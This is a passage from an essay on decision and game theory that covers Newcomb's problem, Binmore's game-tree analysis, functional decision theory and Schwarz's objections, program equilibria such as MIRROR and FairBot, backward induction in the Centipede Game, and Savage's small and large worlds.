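The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to Gauthier's earlier argument that a good disposition makes the actions that follow from it rational. Richard Chappell presented a version of the objection to LessWrong in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. In it, Tom has a transparent disposition to carry out his threats, whatever happens to him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbor Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, and Joe does so. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats,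 and Tom sees this and leaves him alone. One day a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten Joe again. Joe ignores him and they both die. Taking the pill may have been a good bet, but that doesn't make it sensible to ignore a man who is about to set off a bomb.

The same is true of two CLINTs. If Alice can still choose after Bob has committed himself, she gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If she can't, she has no decision to make.

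### Binmore's version of Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem only one player has to be readable. Binmore's version has two boxes. The second certainly contains $1, and the first contains either $2 or nothing. Alice may take the first box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Bob has already decided whether to fill the first box. He knows Alice so well that he always predicts her correctly, and he put in the $2 only if he predicted that she would one-box. Alice's payoffs in dollars are:

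| | First box full | First box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice one-boxes** | 2 | 0 |
| **Alice two-boxes** | 3 | 1 |

These are the same as her payoffs in the give-or-take game, with one-boxing in place of cooperating. Two-boxing gets her a dollar more whatever is in the first box. But since Bob is never wrong, she will leave with $2 if she one-boxes and $1 if she two-boxes. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick, who made the problem famous, took it to show that a strictly dominated option can sometimes maximize a player's payoff. Binmore answers that Nozick might as well have claimed that 2 + 2 = 5, since anything follows from a contradiction. According to Binmore, the problem makes three demands that no game can meet together:

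1. Bob moves first and Alice second.
2. Bob knows what Alice will choose.
3. Alice has at least two options.

Binmore draws two game trees, diagrams that show who moves when and what they know at the time, and each of them breaks one condition. In one tree Alice moves first and Bob sees what she does, so condition 1 fails. Bob can now make his decision depend on hers, which gives him four strategies:

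| | Always fill | Fill only if she one-boxes | Fill only if she two-boxes | Never fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice one-boxes** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice two-boxes** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If Bob fills the box only when she one-boxes, as the story requires, she gets $2 by one-boxing and $1 by two-boxing. One-boxing is therefore not dominated, and Binmore has no objection to it in this game.

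In the other tree, Bob moves first, and Alice chooses without knowing what he did. Condition 2 fails because Bob acts before Alice has made a choice he could know. Her payoffs are the four in the earlier table, and two-boxing strictly dominates. Bob could be sure of her choice if she had only one option, but that would break condition 3. Binmore concludes that Nozick used one game to argue that one-boxing pays and the other to argue that it is dominated, so it is not paradoxical for Alice to play them differently.

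*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) makes a similar diagnosis using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. According to the paper, the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing assume incompatible nets, and neither the accuracy of the prediction nor whether it comes before or after the choice makes a difference. José Luis Bermúdez goes further in a collection of essays edited by Arif Ahmed, arguing that Newcomb problems are not possible. *Newcomb's Problem*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses the collection.

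### Knowing a choice by knowing how someone decides

Binmore's three conditions contradict each other only if Bob must learn Alice's choice by observing it. He might instead know how she makes up her mind. Suppose you run a chess program that uses no randomness and see which move it plays from some position. You then know what a second copy will play from the same position before it starts. The second copy still compares all the legal moves and would play a different one if its evaluation came out differently, so in that sense it has more than one choice. Similarly, if Alice decides by a fixed procedure and Bob has worked through it, all three conditions can hold.

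Binmore could reply that this isn't what a game theorist means by a choice. A game tree allows every combination of moves, including those in which Alice does the opposite of what Bob predicted. With a perfect predictor those combinations never occur, so she can never get $3 or nothing. Binmore is right that no standard game tree represents such a situation, but this is a limitation of game trees, not a contradiction in the story. The argument that Alice should take both boxes because doing so is dominant also relies on these missing outcomes. It assumes that she *would* get $3 if she took both boxes after Bob had filled the first, even though this never happens.

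Bob cannot always predict Alice's choice from knowing her procedure. If she tosses a coin, he can know only the odds. If the first box is transparent, she can resolve to take both boxes when it is full and only the first when it is empty, and then any prediction Bob makes will be wrong. No perfect predictor could exist in that case, so Binmore's charge of contradiction would be correct. In the ordinary version, Alice cannot see into the first box, so she cannot use this strategy.

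A commenter on Chappell's post took a position much like Binmore's, comparing Newcomb's problem to dividing by zero. The commenter called a perfect predictor impossible and recommended replacing unrealistic one-shot problems with repeated games, or with games watched by people the players might meet later. Others replied that people predict each other all the time, for example when they choose presents, and that the puzzle still arises if the predictor is right only 87 percent of the time. One suggested that a predictor could scan a person's brain and simulate it. The commenter kept the same view of Newcomb's problem, but came to think that publishing one's own unchangeable source code is much the same as making a commitment in advance. Publishing the code would then be a move in something like the Film Star Game.

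### A predictor who is sometimes wrong

Binmore agrees that the three conditions are consistent if Bob can make mistakes. He constructs such a game by adding chance events to the tree in which Bob moves first, and these events sometimes prevent Alice from going against Bob's prediction. He insists that "no amount of juggling with the parameters" can make a strictly dominated option the best one.

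For example, suppose that Bob fills the first box half the time, and that chance then forces Alice to match his prediction in 80 percent of cases. She chooses freely in the other 20 percent, and Bob is right in half of those, so he is right 90 percent of the time overall. Yet whenever Alice has a choice, she gets a dollar more by taking both boxes.

This is correct, but Bob predicts better than chance only when Alice has no choice. One-boxers have in mind a predictor who is good at predicting free choices. If Bob is equally reliable whichever way Alice decides, the average payoffs are the same as for players who usually match in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so one-boxing has the higher average if he is right more than three quarters of the time. The usual version of the problem puts $1,000 in the sure box and $1 million or nothing in the other, which lowers the threshold to 50.05 percent. Binmore's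 small stakes therefore make one-boxing look harder to justify than it usually does.

Binmore can still say that averages of this kind are irrelevant, because Alice can't change what is in the box. This is the view of causal decision theory, on which people should judge each option by what choosing it would cause. It supports two-boxing however accurate the predictor is. But a one-boxer will dispute that people should choose this way, and Binmore assumes it in his game trees.

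### Yudkowsky's case for one-boxing

Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* uses the larger stakes. The predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right in all 100 cases. Everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, and everyone who took one got $1 million. This is better evidence than the observation that people tend to act alike, because it covers both choices. It suggests that the $1 million box is almost certain to be full if you one-box and almost certain to be empty if you don't.

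Yudkowsky's main principle is that rational agents should win. Two-boxers usually say that irrational people end up richer because Omega rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky replies that Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and that a two-boxer was free to reason differently. It would be different if Omega paid people for having a certain gene, or for picking the last option in alphabetical order because it came last.

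He tests this on a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce. Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She admits to Irene, who got the million, that she wishes she were the type of person who one-boxes. Joyce thinks this is consistent, because Rachel envies Irene's options, not her choice. Yudkowsky thinks she does envy the choice, and that nobody should claim to be more rational than someone whose mere choice they envy. Chappell sides with Joyce. He says Rachel would really like to have a one-boxer's disposition when Omega makes its prediction, then surprise everyone by taking both boxes.

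Chappell's description of what Rachel wants seems right, but if Omega is as good as its record, she can't have it. Only people Omega misjudges leave with $1,001,000, and there haven't been any. Yudkowsky's principle is therefore a good guide to what kind of person to be before Omega arrives, and causal decision theorists agree. If Alice can bind herself before Bob makes his prediction, she gets $2 by committing to one-box and $1 by committing to two-box. Her commitment is then the first move, as in the tree where Binmore also allows one-boxing. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz points out that such a commitment would turn her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision. Yudkowsky goes further and says that Alice should one-box even if she has never bound herself.

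His post gives reasons for wanting a theory that recommends this, but doesn't set one out. He later supplied timeless decision theory and then, with Nate Soares, functional decision theory. A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if her decision procedure recommended taking one box to anyone in her position, rather than what would happen if she took one box. Bob made his prediction by working out what that procedure recommends, so a different recommendation would have meant a different prediction. In effect, the theory treats Alice as though she moved first and Bob saw her move, although Bob actually moves first.

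### Schwarz's criticism

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in the post *On Functional Decision Theory*. Neither this post nor Yudkowsky's mentions Binmore, but parts of the argument are very close to Binmore's. Schwarz remarks that functional decision theory closely resembles Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement*, which the paper did not discuss.

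Schwarz's most vivid objection uses transparent boxes. You can see $1,000 in one box and $1 million in the other, and the predictor is very reliable but not perfect. Under functional decision theory, you should leave the $1,000 behind, because if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably not have put in the million. Schwarz finds this insane, since the million is in front of you. He says the same about refusing a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse because people who would not pay are less likely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed.

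Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept. He also questions whether followers of their theory do better, because the answer depends on which people one compares. Suppose that the transparent-box predictor is right 99 percent of the time. People who always take one box average $990,000, and people who always take both average $11,000. Among people who find both boxes full, however, those who take both get $1,001,000 and those who take one get $1,000,000. The first comparison favors the policy of taking one box, while the second favors the act of taking both, as in Parfit's story about Joe. A reader replied that such cases are impossible if the predictor is perfect, since a two-boxer would never find both boxes full. Schwarz answered that he meant the predictor to be fallible.

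In another of his cases, the theory seems to do badly even by its own standard. Having a child would make your life miserable, and your father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory implied that people should not have children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under the theory you should have the child. But your father's decision is long past, and you could have had a better life without a child.

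A more technical objection recalls Binmore's remark about 2 + 2 = 5. Schwarz explains that functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false supposition, including that the box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions and treat this as the main open problem for their theory. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to cover every case, but it is less troubling in Newcomb's problem, where Alice does not yet know what her procedure will recommend and can ask what Bob would have predicted either way.

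Schwarz also proposes getting cooperation by changing what the agents care about. In his example, a woman and her clone each face 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. Suppose that each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve 2 years in total if the woman also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is now weakly dominant, so cooperating doesn't require a new theory of rationality. Binmore would add that the two are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

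An agent of this kind would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doesn't think this matters much, because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. A reply to Chappell's post describes a possible exception, in which two opposing AI systems have obtained each other's source code and each acts on a simulation of what the other would do.

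## Computing players, backward induction and small worlds

Binmore suggested studying games between players who can read each other's programs. This was part of his work on how players think, a subject orthodox game theory mostly leaves out. When Binmore (1987) published the first part of *Modeling Rational Players*, he could name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games with successive moves, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He distinguished two ways players might reach an equilibrium. In an eductive process, they reach it by reasoning, so Alice has to reproduce Bob's thinking, including his thinking about hers. In an evolutive process, they reach it by trial and error, as experience or natural selection gradually eliminates strategies that do badly.

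Binmore's account of how fairness norms evolved is evolutive, but Hofstadter's players are eductive because they meet once and can rely only on their reasoning. In the second part of the paper, Binmore (1988) explores what modeling such players as computing machines involves.

### Predicting an opponent's program

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of instructions and never runs out of memory. Mathematicians generally believe that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could describe exactly. In Binmore's model, each player is a Turing machine whose program the opponent can read. Rubinstein restates this work in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and traces many of its ideas to Binmore and the economist Luca Anderlini.

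A perfectly rational machine might be expected to predict any opponent and then choose the best reply. But no machine can predict every opponent:

1. Suppose that a machine called ORACLE could do it. Given any program, ORACLE would always finish its calculation and announce what that program does on reading ORACLE.
2. A programmer can write a program that reconstructs its own text. Such a program can calculate what an opponent does on reading it.
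3. Let CONTRARY be a program that makes this calculation, waits for the result, and then does the opposite of whatever the opponent has announced.
4. If ORACLE announces that CONTRARY will cooperate, CONTRARY defects. If ORACLE announces that CONTRARY will defect, CONTRARY cooperates.
5. So ORACLE is either wrong about CONTRARY or never finishes, and in both cases it fails to predict this opponent.

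ORACLE could instead run its opponent's program and report the result. It would be right whenever that program finished, but two machines that simulate each other this way will run forever.

None of this helps a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A machine that always defects gives the best reply to every opponent without reading a line of their programs. Prediction matters in games where the best reply depends on what the opponent does, such as this one from Rubinstein, with Alice's payoffs first:

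| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice plays top** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice plays middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice plays bottom** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Alice should play top if Bob plays left, and bottom if he plays right. Rubinstein assumes that a player whose machine never finishes makes a default move, which here is middle for Alice and right for Bob. Bob's machine can calculate Alice's move, then play right if she plays top and left if she plays bottom, so her reply is wrong in both cases. If her machine never finishes, she plays middle, which is worse than top whatever he does. So no machine for Alice gives the best reply to every machine Bob might have.

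Bob's machine does not serve him well either. When Alice plays top, he gets 2 by playing right and could have had 3. The result therefore shows that a player can't be ready for every possible opponent, including perverse ones, but not that two sensible players can't work each other out. Rubinstein doubts the result matters much in practice. He thinks simpler limits on time, memory and the ability to calculate cause the more interesting difficulties.

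J. V. Howard, also at the London School of Economics, took up Binmore's suggestion and found a kind of prediction that works. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) imagines giving every program the same amount of time but running some on faster computers. A fast program can calculate what a slow one will do and then make the same move, so the slow program is in effect facing Newcomb's predictor and does best to cooperate. However much time a program uses, another could use more and predict it, so there is no "godlike program superior to all others". Binmore is therefore right that nobody could predict everyone, at least if some of them can work through the predictor's own reasoning, but a predictor who only has to foresee Alice avoids this problem.

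### Programs that recognize each other

Howard's main aim was to find a model in which the argument of Rapoport and Hofstadter makes sense. In his imaginary tournament, programs read each other's text and then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the give-or-take game. A program called MIRROR cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Suppose five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect each play the other nine once. A MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13, while a defector gets a total of 9.

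MIRROR has to recognize its own text. It can't store a copy of that text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard instead builds the program from a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's text is the quoted words followed by the same words in quotation marks. Only a program with the same text passes.

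MIRROR therefore cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If somebody adds an extra space to one copy, the two versions will defect against each other, though they work in the same way. Howard remarks that cooperation within groups that differ only minutely is "scarcely unknown in the real world".

Binmore could object that two copies of one program are a single player, as he says of genetically identical twins. Howard answers that the programs need to match only in the part that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also describes a pair of programs that cooperate and are clearly two players, since each recognizes the other but not itself.

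*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) removes the need for matching text by replacing recognition with proof. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The paper came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, and LessWrong readers commented on a draft.

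Rubinstein considered a player who reasons, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C." He found this rule defective because it is not a procedure a machine can carry out, and because two players who follow it could consistently both cooperate or both defect. FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and this small change settles what two FairBots do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

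1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. This follows directly from FairBot's program. The formal system in which FairBot looks for proofs can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system which can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both FairBots find it, and they cooperate.

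As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it to get more than 2. Two FairBots get 2 each, so neither side would gain by entering a different program. FairBot also avoids ORACLE's difficulty, because it defects when it has no proof instead of trying to predict every opponent. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when defecting would earn 3. Since a real program can't search for proofs forever, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to programs with limited resources.

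These results improve on Gauthier's case for cooperation. The choice between MIRROR and always defecting has the same payoffs as the choice between CLINT and JOHN in the Film Star Game, but there an actor could pass for a CLINT and then defect. Any program that defects against MIRROR must have different text from MIRROR's, and nobody can prove that it cooperates, so it can't deceive MIRROR in the same way.

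But they do not refute Binmore. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* calls the game in which players choose programs a "meta-game", and a pair of programs that neither player would want to replace is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Binmore can reply, as he does about the Film Star Game, that choosing such a program may be rational in the meta-game without making cooperation rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

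Howard could reply that this objection takes too much for granted. Game theorists usually assume that the players know each other to be rational, and he points out that this has no definite meaning until someone defines "rational". He assumes instead that the players know each other's programs. This is a reasonable way to make the assumption precise, and it was Binmore's own idea. But it gives the players far more information than Hofstadter's twenty friends had, so MIRROR and FairBot solve a different game from the one Binmore analyzes. It may often be the right game for computer programs, but it is not the right one for two strangers with sealed envelopes.

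### What a surprising move tells the other player

In the work on machines, Binmore asks what a rational player can know about an opponent before the game. His dispute with orthodox theory over backward induction concerns what a player learns during it. His usual example is the Centipede Game, devised by the economist Robert Rosenthal. In this version Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again, and each can either stop the game or go on:

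| | Alice gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice stops at her first move | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Alice stops at her second move | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction starts from the end of the game, at Alice's second move, where she would stop to get 3 rather than 2. Bob, expecting this, would stop and take 2, since going on would get him only 1. So Alice should stop at once and take 1, although both players would do better if neither ever stopped. Balkenborg and Winter (1997) call backward induction "the most natural and compelling solution concept" for games of this kind.

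Now suppose Alice goes on. Bob had expected a rational Alice to stop, so either she isn't rational or he has misunderstood her. If he thinks she will go on again with probability *q*, going on is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to him and stopping is worth 2. He should go on if *q* is more than 1/3. Alice can anticipate this. If she goes on and plans to stop at her second move, she gets 3 if Bob goes on and nothing if he stops. So she should go on if she thinks the probability that he will go on is more than 1/3.

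In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore says he first questioned the principle in 1987. He holds that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone had deviated. Alice stays on the path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and Bob would be foolish to ignore that evidence. A model of a player therefore has to include irrational as well as rational behavior. How Bob should read the evidence depends on the circumstances. If he thinks Alice's finger slipped, he should expect her to stop next time, so he should stop now. If he thinks she always goes on, he should go on too. In the published version, Binmore (1997) argues that formal treatments leave out the context needed to decide such questions.

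Aumann (1995) defends the orthodox view in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*. He proves that play follows the path of backward induction if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The proof assumes that the players would choose rationally even at moves they know they will never reach. According to Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, players in Aumann's model stay on the path because they know that, after any deviation, everybody would follow backward induction from there. Binmore doubts that players would return to backward induction after a deviation.

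Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, avoids the difficulty for this game by assuming only that the players choose rationally at moves they actually reach. In his proof for three moves, Alice would stop if play reached her second move. Bob would know this, so he would stop for 2 rather than go on and get 1. Bob's move is therefore the last that play could reach. If Alice went on at the start, she would then know that she was about to get nothing when she could have had 1, so she stops.

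Aumann's proof is correct, but it shows only that Alice's going on is inconsistent with common knowledge of rationality. Binmore complains that the proof makes no reference to what she believes Bob would do if she went on. We need to know what Bob would do to explain why stopping is better, and by the time he moved he would know that Aumann's assumption had failed. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), Binmore later argues that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

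The two agree about what happens in equilibrium. Alice stops at once in every Nash equilibrium of the three-move game, and, as Howard notes, players always defect in every Nash equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. So even if Binmore's doubts about backward induction are justified, those players have no cooperative equilibrium.

Binmore rejects the orthodox account of why Alice stops. On that account, Bob would certainly stop, so she would lose a whole unit by going on. Binmore prefers an equilibrium in which Bob would go on with probability exactly 1/3. Stopping and going on are then worth the same to Alice, so she will go on if she thinks Bob is even slightly more likely to do so. This makes it much less surprising that real people go on, and Binmore thinks it leaves game theorists no excuse for claiming that their theorems have nothing to do with real behavior.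 Rubinstein suspects a simpler explanation. He doesn't think people ordinarily reason using proof by induction, though it is a standard tool in mathematics.

### Small and large worlds

Binmore objects that Aumann's theorem, though validly proved, leaves out something important. He makes the same complaint about Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. It holds that a rational person assigns a probability to every relevant possibility, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who created the modern version in the 1950s, thought it would be "preposterous" to apply it outside a small world.

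Savage explained the distinction with two proverbs, which Binmore (2007) repeats in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. A LessWrong commenter who learned the term from Binmore's book *Rational Decisions* gives chess as an example of a small world, because the rules determine every position that could follow from the present one. For a large world, the commenter uses Binmore's example of people who believed that the earth was flat. They would have gained little by listing every other shape it might have and giving each one a probability.

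In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) explains that Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent, so a gambler who feels lucky at roulette can satisfy them and still be wrong about the odds. To do better, Alice has to look ahead and ask what she would believe after each possible course of events. Her first answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they fit together, giving more weight to those she is more confident about. Only then can she summarize them in a single set of starting probabilities, known as a prior. Bayes' rule is then just a way of keeping track of conclusions she has already reached.

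Modern Bayesians usually work the other way round, beginning with a prior and deriving all later beliefs from it. Binmore thinks they have no good account of where the prior comes from. If something happens that Alice never considered, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008, she has good reason to think again instead of mechanically updating. Binmore compares people who apply the theory everywhere to flat-earthers. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle covering a large part of the globe add up to much more.

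He does not extend this criticism to game theory, because a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". The rules list every move and every payoff, but in a game like chess nobody can examine every line of play they allow. Binmore acknowledges this kind of problem and notes that unlimited computing speed would not remove it, since some mathematical propositions are undecidable. Judging whether a real situation has the rules and payoffs of a given game is also a large-world problem.

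Binmore proposes replacing a single probability with a lower and an upper one for events that Alice has not thought through. For example, an urn might hold 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing white could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, values a bet on white using a weighted average of these two limits. If Alice gives the lower limit a weight of 60 percent, she treats white as though its probability were about 0.27, so she prefers to bet on red.

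This preference, which psychologists and economists call ambiguity aversion, is common in experiments. But when Binmore and two colleagues tested for it in a setting closer to a small world, they found very little of it. The preference seemed to depend mainly on how far subjects could suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw.

*Rational Decisions* applies upper and lower probabilities to games through what Binmore calls muddled strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses a move with a device whose odds are known, such as a die. A muddled strategy instead uses a device that has only upper and lower probabilities, so an opponent can't assign exact odds to the move. Mixed strategies are the special case in which the upper and lower probabilities are equal. Muddled strategies give players more ways to be unpredictable, but they don't make cooperation rational in the one-shot Prisoner's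 Dilemma, because defecting is better however likely the opponent is to cooperate.
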